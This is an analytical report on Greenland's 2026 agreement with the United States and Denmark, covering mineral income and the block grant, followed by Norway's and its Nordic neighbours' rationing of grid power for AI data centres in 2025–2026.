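In a January 2025 poll, 85% of Greenlanders did not want to leave Denmark to join the United States, and 6% did. Most want independence eventually, and mineral income could help replace the grant Greenland receives from Denmark. The grant is a little over 4 billion kroner a year (about $600 million), roughly half of the Greenlandic government's revenue. Under the 2009 self-government law, Greenland keeps its mineral income, but Denmark cuts the grant by half of any amount above 75 million kroner a year.

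If Greenland's treasury received a quarter of the $200 million in the Tanbreez example, that would be about 325 million kroner. The grant would fall by 125 million, leaving Greenland 200 million better off. That could pay for some schools and roads but not for independence, because bringing the grant down to zero would take more than 8 billion kroner in mineral income, or about 25 such mines.

Greenland's leaders said they signed the agreement so that Greenlanders could feel secure. Múte Egede, the foreign minister, called this the main purpose, according to B.T.'s *Grønland er med i ny aftale for at give grønlænderne tryghed* (2026). After the Danish vote, Nielsen wrote that it had been a difficult time and that many people had worried about their country and its future.

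Mining companies saw new openings, and Greenland's business association said the deal had removed the risk of a takeover, which makes investments easier to judge (Jørgensen (2026), in *Aftale skaber ro og øger forventningerne i erhvervslivet*). This implies that the American threats had themselves been bad for mining.

The doubts were mostly about what Greenland gave up. *Danmark-kritiker er bekymret for aftale* (Martinsen, 2026) reports that Aki-Matilda Høegh-Dam, a member of Greenland's parliament and a critic of Denmark, asked before the text came out for a clearer explanation of the deal. In *Arktis-ekspert om ny Grønlandsaftale* (Klingert, 2026), the Danish scholar Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen said that Greenlanders can no longer keep several options open.

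Losing Chinese investors as an option matters most for independence. A small new state that needed to replace 4 billion kroner a year would normally seek competing offers from Chinese, American and European investors. Greenland has agreed in advance to exclude the Chinese, and it received no promise of American money in return, apart from a preference for local companies in contracts at the bases.

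### Security, minerals or ownership

In December 2025 Trump said the United States needed Greenland for national security, not minerals. At Davos a month later he said that rare earths are plentiful but processing is scarce, and that Greenland's rare earths lie under hundreds of feet of ice. He was right about processing, but the two big southern deposits are on ice-free land.

Other officials, and at times Trump himself, said otherwise. Mike Waltz, shortly before he became national security adviser in January 2025, told Fox News the interest in Greenland was about critical minerals and natural resources. In October 2025, American officials discussed taking a stake of about 8% in Critical Metals. On the day of the Davos framework, Trump told CNBC the United States and its allies would share in mineral rights.

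The treaty is better evidence than any of these remarks, because it records what Washington insisted on after eight months of bargaining. Its main terms concern bases, access and the exclusion of rival armies. The preamble names Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, as one purpose of American access, and mentions minerals only among existing forms of cooperation. Unlike in Congo, American companies did not get first offer on deposits. The United States obtained the means to keep China out of Greenland's minerals, but it will have to compete with other buyers for the ore.

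The seizure test helps show why minerals alone could not have justified a takeover. A mine like the one above would produce metal worth $200 million a year, or $4 billion over twenty years. If American industry valued that metal at $10 billion, buying it would bring a gain of $6 billion. Suppose also that an invasion was certain to succeed and cost nothing.

The United States would then have to replace the Danish grant, at $12 billion over the same period. Seizing Greenland would lose $2 billion even before any European sanctions. A much larger mining industry would improve that result, but it would also raise the gain from buying, and Greenland was willing to sell to American companies all along.

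Bases in Greenland may have very large military value, but the United States already had the right to operate there. When military leaders looked into acquiring the island in the 1950s, the State Department concluded that they could already do most of what they wanted there. Conquest would have added little to that and put the NATO alliance at risk.

So neither security nor minerals explains why Trump wanted to own Greenland. His own reason, which he gave the *New York Times* in January 2026, was that ownership was "psychologically needed for success". The simplest reading is that he wanted the territory for its own sake, while his officials had more specific aims that a treaty could meet.

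The threat can be read more favourably as a bargaining tactic. Washington gained a permanent treaty and a veto over investors, and Denmark might have refused both in a friendlier negotiation. But Danish leaders had repeatedly said they would accept more American troops, and Greenland was already drafting its screening law. Greenland began consulting on the law after Trump had renewed his demands, so nobody can say how much it would have conceded without them.

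AI is the weakest explanation for the dispute. Trump first proposed the purchase three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Truman made his offer before the transistor was invented. Lipstein and Kneese are right that the administration connects Greenland's minerals with its technology policy, and China's 2025 export controls made the supply of heavy rare earths seem more urgent. But data centres are minor buyers of rare earths, and car makers and arms makers would want the Tanbreez deposit just as much if there were no data centres.

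## Norway and its neighbours ration power for data centres, 2025–2026

Unlike Kangerlussuaq, northern Norway has big power stations near a fjord with room to build. In 2025 it also had the lowest average electricity price in Europe. Developers asked for so much power that in November 2026 Norway stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centres, and the government began deciding which ones it wants.

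### Narvik and Hemnes

In July 2025 OpenAI announced an AI campus at Kvandal, outside the port of Narvik. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the site would have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and 230 MW of capacity, which might grow by another 290 MW. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, would build the site and own half of it, and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would own the other half.

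OpenAI presented itself as the first customer but never signed a contract. It had wanted about half the capacity, Quartz (2026) reported. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips at the site, in addition to an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The rental starts in 2027 (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). Nscale now manages the project alone, though Aker's main owner, Kjell Inge Røkke, has a dominant position in Nscale. Some Norwegian media were still calling the Narvik site OpenAI's data centre in the autumn.

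The change of tenant made no difference to the power system. At 70% average use, which the Norwegian energy regulator assumes for data centres, a 230 MW site takes about 1.4 TWh a year. In June 2026 Nscale proposed a data centre of up to 1 GW at Hemnes, further south in the same county, which would take up to 6.1 TWh a year at the same average use. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, pointed out that other projects would first have to drop out of an already full queue.

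### A surplus with too many claims on it

The regulator, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE), reported in May 2026 that Norway produced a record 161 TWh in 2025 and used 138 TWh, leaving a surplus of 23 TWh (*Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030*, 2026). The surplus would be about 15 TWh in a year of average weather, and NVE expects it to fall to 4 TWh by 2030. Norway has been adding only about 0.6 TWh of new production a year.

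NVE expects data centres to use 8 TWh in 2030, up from 3.3 TWh in 2025. That increase accounts for a little under half of the expected 11 TWh fall in the power surplus. Most of the rest comes from the electrification of industry and transport, so the surplus would shrink without AI too, but more slowly.

The forecast depends heavily on how many projects get built. NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) counts a project at 25% of its planned consumption if it has only a reservation, 50% once the company has decided to invest, and 75% once construction has begun. A 400 MW project with only a reservation would use 2.5 TWh a year if completed, so it adds 0.6 TWh to the forecast. In March 2026 developers held reservations for 3,500 MW, which at 70% use would take 21.5 TWh a year. If all these projects were running at full scale in 2030, the expected surplus of 4 TWh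 would become a deficit of 12 or 13 TWh. That is very unlikely by 2030, because NVE estimates that the first stage of a project takes five years on average from reservation to completion.

The percentages are partly guesswork. NVE says few Norwegian data-centre projects have been cancelled recently, but developers dropped many of the plans they made around 2019. The consultancy DNV expects about 12% of projects with grid connection requests to be built within ten years.

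By November, 800 MW of data centres in Norway were connected to the grid, another 4,200 MW had a reservation and 9,100 MW were in the queue, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Developers had enquired about a further 18,000 MW. The total is about 32,000 MW, compared with a national peak demand of just over 25,000 MW.

The location of the power surplus matters as much as its size. Full power lines keep cheap northern electricity from reaching the south, so prices can differ greatly between Norway's five zones.

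| Price zone | Average price, 2025 (øre per kWh) | Price in one cold week, February 2026 (øre per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 143 |
| Middle | 25 | 147 |
| The three southern zones | 55–77 | 125–150 |

Ten øre per kilowatt-hour is roughly $10 per MWh, so in 2025 a data centre in the north paid around $50 per MWh less for power than one in the south. That advantage can disappear quickly. In one week of February 2026, cold weather and weak winds made the whole Nordic region a net importer, and power was more expensive in northern Norway than in the south-west (NVE, *Kraftsituasjonen veke 7*, 2026).

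### From refusal to licensing

The Conservatives and the Socialist Left Party (SV) called for a national licensing system for data centres in the summer of 2026. Digi.no's *Høyre og SV etterlyser konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026) counted 113 registered data centres, and the grid operator, Statnett, had reserved 240 MW for Google's new site at Skien alone. Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, rejected the proposal and still opposed it in late August. She thought energy policy should deal with power shortages, and she warned that licensing could break the rules of the European Economic Area, through which Norway takes part in the EU's single market (Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026)).

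Torgeir Micaelsen replaced Tung in September. The following month NVE warned that continued growth in data centres could make Norway dependent on power imports in cold, dry years and raise household electricity prices by 35 to 55% (Berge (2026), *Må få kontroll på datasentrene*). NVE's director, Kjetil Lund, said that importing more power would leave the country more exposed to "the Putins" and "the Trumps" of the world. The northern utility Troms Kraft had already called the region's power shortage a security problem in August (Lund-Olsen (2026), *Krafttopp advarer om sårbart strømnett*).

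The consultancy Menon, working for the government, calculated that more data centres would add 5 to 11 øre per kWh to the price of power by 2035, depending on the zone and on growth. Five øre is less than a tenth of what southern Norway paid in 2025, but half of what the north paid. Menon's estimate is probably too high because it assumes that nobody builds new power plants in response.

On 9 November the government announced that it would introduce licensing for data centres. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data centre that wanted to come, according to newsinenglish.no's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026). Existing data centres would also need licences, under transitional rules, and cryptocurrency miners could expect a refusal. The article suggested that the policy might help the Labour government,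 which has no majority in parliament, pass its budget.

Arne Holm, a commentator at High North News, thinks politicians could have acted years earlier under existing law (*Now the Norwegian Parliament Wants to Regulate Data Centres*, 2026). He has a point about the law, but he also blames unregulated data centres for Norway's high electricity prices, which is much harder to defend. The state began subsidising household bills in December 2021, and data centres had used less than 1 TWh the year before. Expensive European gas and low reservoirs explain that price crisis far better.

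### What the pause stops

Norwegian grid companies must in principle connect new customers and build the lines they need. A developer applies to the grid company, which checks whether the network can carry the load. If it can, and the project is mature enough, the company reserves the capacity at no charge. If the network can't carry the load, the project joins the queue. Statnett tightened its maturity test from 1 July 2026 to favour developers who are likely to build (Sævold (2026), in *Statnett vil rydde i strømkøen*). A large data centre also needs Statnett's technical approval before it switches on.

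Statnett stopped making new reservations for data centres, and stopped accepting most applications for technical approval, on the day the government announced licensing. The pause will end by 1 August 2027. Statnett introduced it because a data centre's software can change the site's power draw very quickly, and because a disturbance on the grid can make many sites disconnect at once, as happened in Virginia in 2024. Statnett will use the time to write rules on when data centres may disconnect and how fast their demand may change.

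The pause still allows substantial growth. Sites with the necessary approvals can connect, and Statnett may accept some small projects and some that are nearly ready. Aasland told parliament that up to 900 MW could come online in the meantime (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). That would more than double the 800 MW connected in November. At 70% use, the additional 900 MW would take 5.5 TWh a year, slightly more than all the growth NVE forecast up to 2030. But individual developers may be badly affected. Of 24 reservations due to come into use before 1 August, only six can go ahead as normal (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*).

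On 3 December the Conservatives, Labour, the Progress Party, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats, who together have a majority, agreed on a compromise. Parliament is due to vote on it on 11 December. It calls for a national plan, a study of licensing and regular removal of unrealistic projects from the queue. The five parties also want rules for safe connection in place before the pause ends, according to *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). As of November, the government planned to present the main principles of licensing in autumn 2027, after the pause has expired, but the Centre Party says the study must be finished before then.

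The parties also want the government to study a fee for large unused reservations, which a developer would lose by abandoning the project. At a hypothetical 100,000 kroner per megawatt a year, a speculator holding 360 MW in each of five places would pay 180 million kroner a year, about $18 million, and would probably give up most of them. A company committed to building a 360 MW AI campus would pay $3.6 million a year for its one site, which is tiny next to the campus's cost of around $18 billion. The fee should therefore discourage weak projects but do little to limit the richest companies.

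### Who wants the power, and on what terms

The Red Party wants to stop allocating power and grid capacity to new data centres until new rules are in place, with exceptions for essential public services. Parliament would then decide on every project of 25 MW or more. SV, the Greens, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats also backed a temporary halt in November, though the last two then signed the compromise as well. Labour prefers to choose among projects. In *Vi må stille krav til datasentre*, the party says large users should pay more of the grid costs they cause and that the state might take a share in especially useful data centres.

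Nobody has yet settled what "useful" means. Evertiq reports that data centres create relatively few jobs once they are running, and research by Sintef, NTNU and the national statistics office, SSB, found that Norway would eventually earn less from them than from other industry. But hospitals and power companies use Microsoft's cloud, so ranking data centres by jobs per megawatt would penalise services that Norwegians rely on.

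Other industries compete for the same connections. In spring 2026 Statnett paused reservations for large new projects in most of northern Norway and lowered a consumption limit in the far north-east. High North News' *Alarmed by Power Crisis in Northern Norway* described the pressure on businesses there, including the Sydvaranger iron ore mine near the Russian border. Narvik lies inside the area, but Nscale had secured its capacity earlier. The Progress Party wants to put households, defence, emergency services and existing industry ahead of newcomers, but under the current pause Statnett still holds capacity for data centres at the front of the queue while other customers wait.

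A similar dispute concerns flexible connections, which would let a company get power sooner if it agreed to disconnect when the grid is strained. This makes good use of spare capacity, but the Red Party objects that data centres already own backup generators and so would find the terms easier to accept than factories would (MojaNorwegia's *What's next for electricity in Norway?*).

Data-centre companies mostly accept the fee and dislike the other conditions. Microsoft would support a deposit that developers lose if they miss agreed deadlines, but it and the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure warn that a requirement to supply new generation could amount to a ban, because power plants take so long to build. The industry veteran Haakon Bryhni called eight months "an eternity" in AI (Sævold (2026), in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*), and the industry association expects data centres to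 go to other countries if the rules are too strict. On 2 December, more than three weeks into the pause, Nscale took an option on a 360 MW project at Bjerkreim in the south-west, which is still in the queue. An option is cheap and depends on getting a connection, but buying one shows that Nscale had not given up on Norway.

Host towns have a financial interest in data centres. Norwegian municipalities that gave up rivers for hydropower can buy some electricity cheaply, up to a limit that rises with local consumption, including that of data centres. If a data centre let a town buy another 100 GWh a year at 12 øre per kWh and resell it at 60 øre, the town would earn 48 million kroner a year. At northern Norway's 2025 price of 10 øre, it would have earned nothing.

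In May 2026 the energy ministry stopped counting data centres towards the limit. Under the compromise, towns can still include projects whose owners made their final investment decision before 6 May, and the government will consider counting part of the consumption of newer projects. Jobs are a weaker reason for towns to accept data centres. The research foundation Fafo found that two of the largest sites each employed the equivalent of 80 to 220 full-time workers in operations, including customers' and suppliers' staff.

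Data centres affect Sámi reindeer herders more through the power they use than through their buildings, because wind farms and power lines cover much more land. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms at Fosen, in central Norway, were invalid because they violated the herders' right to practise their culture. The turbines kept running, and the herders later reached settlements with the owners. The Sámi Parliament, the elected body that represents the Sámi in Norway, has opposed many wind and power-line projects on grazing land.

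The two Fosen wind farms' 151 turbines produce roughly 1.8 TWh a year. Covering the 5 TWh that data centres are due to add to demand by 2030 would take almost three times as many turbines. The compromise calls for a study of whether data centres should build or pay for new power production. Voters elsewhere may like such a requirement, but it could bring more turbines to reindeer pasture, so herders would have reason to prefer a limit on demand.

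### Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Iceland

Norway acted later than some of its neighbours. In March 2026 Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, paused large new connections for three months, when data centres accounted for 14 GW of the roughly 60 GW in its queue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*. In June a broad majority of the Danish parliament agreed to replace first come, first served with four priority groups. Ordinary data centres are generally in the lowest group, but one that supports a "critical function" for society, a term the plan did not clearly define, can be in the highest. Danish law has since defined a socially useful data centre, and Norway may do the same (Tveitdal, 2026, *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*).

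The other three countries have relied more on taxes and contracts. Finland's government decided in 2025 to end a reduced electricity tax for data centres, worth about €22 per MWh. Sweden ended its discount in 2023, and NVE says it is among the countries that have limited connections or taken other steps to manage long queues. In Iceland, the state-owned utility Landsvirkjun produces most of the electricity and negotiates with each large customer, so it can ration power by refusing a contract. Argus Media gives Statnett's forecasts for the four countries on the shared Nordic grid.

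| Country | Main restriction on data centres | Data centres' electricity use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Lowest priority for new connections, with exceptions | 8 |
| Finland | End of the lower electricity tax | 4 |
| Norway | Pause in new reservations, then licensing | 7 |
| Sweden | Full electricity tax and measures to manage the queue | 9 |
| Iceland | Utility decides contract by contract | no forecast (the whole country uses about 20) |

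The total for the four countries is 28 TWh, about 5% of their demand, up from 8 TWh in 2024. The Norwegian figure is slightly lower than NVE's newer one.

NVE warned in May that restrictions abroad could send more developers to Norway, and the Norwegian industry association now warns that restrictions in Norway could send them abroad. Developers can apply in several countries at once, so some of the Danish and Norwegian requests may be for the same computers. A common Nordic register of applications would show how many, and would cost almost nothing compared with a power line.

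### Power cables to the neighbours

Norwegians argued about exporting power long before AI data centres became an issue. Sea cables connect southern Norway to Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, so prices there affect Norwegian bills. In June 2026 a heatwave on the continent raised Norwegian prices and exports, although Norwegian power use was about the same as the week before, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen* (2026). Full power lines kept Norwegian prices below those on the continent.

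Norway's Centre Party left the government in January 2025 over EU energy rules. Labour then promised not to renew the two oldest cables to Denmark, which were due to reach the end of their lives in 2026. Sweden's government had rejected a new cable to Germany in 2024, arguing that Germany's single price zone would push up prices in southern Sweden.

A data centre and an export cable have similar effects on Norwegian prices, but only the cable can also bring power in. The two old cables to Denmark can carry about 500 MW, or 4.4 TWh a year if they exported at full capacity year-round. A 500 MW data centre at 70% use would take 3.1 TWh a year, and in a dry year it would still be drawing power when the cables could be importing it. *Lite vann setter Sør-Norges kraftberedskap på prøve* (Teige, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 reservoirs in southern Norway were below their historical range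 for the season and the country was importing more power than it exported. Cutting cables while connecting more data centres would make such a winter harder to get through.

Norway's neighbours have no say in its data-centre policy, but it affects how much power they can buy. If Norway's surplus in a normal year falls from 15 TWh to 4, Denmark, Germany and the others will have 11 TWh less to buy, even if every cable stays open.

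### Who decides

The dispute in Norway is about how to divide grid connections and cheap power among Norwegian users. No foreign government has asked for land or for a say in the outcome. AI makes the dispute much sharper because it accounts for many of the largest requests. Even without AI, Norway would have had to ration connections in the north, where mines and factories also need power.

Foreign demand has nevertheless made ownership part of the debate. Foreign companies own about 90% of Norway's data-centre capacity, according to a Norwegian report that Evertiq cites. SV and the Red Party want officials to be able to require Norwegian control, and the Greens want Norwegian or European ownership. An earlier SV proposal would have made data centres disclose their owners and customers (Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*).

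Tung warned that licensing in general could conflict with European law, and nationality requirements are the most likely to do so. They might also achieve little, since an American company can operate through a European subsidiary. Norway can control electricity more directly. Under a new section of the Energy Act, the authorities can move other customers ahead of a project in the connection queue, and the law firm CMS advises data-centre operators that compensation will be limited. The state already has considerable leverage over a project, whoever owns it, if it can refuse a connection without buying the company out.

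Norway has much less control over the chips. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in Beijing, stores data at Green Mountain's site near Hamar. If the company wanted a large cluster of advanced American chips there, the November 2026 US rule would require the supplier to get a licence from Washington, even if Norway had approved the site and provided the power.
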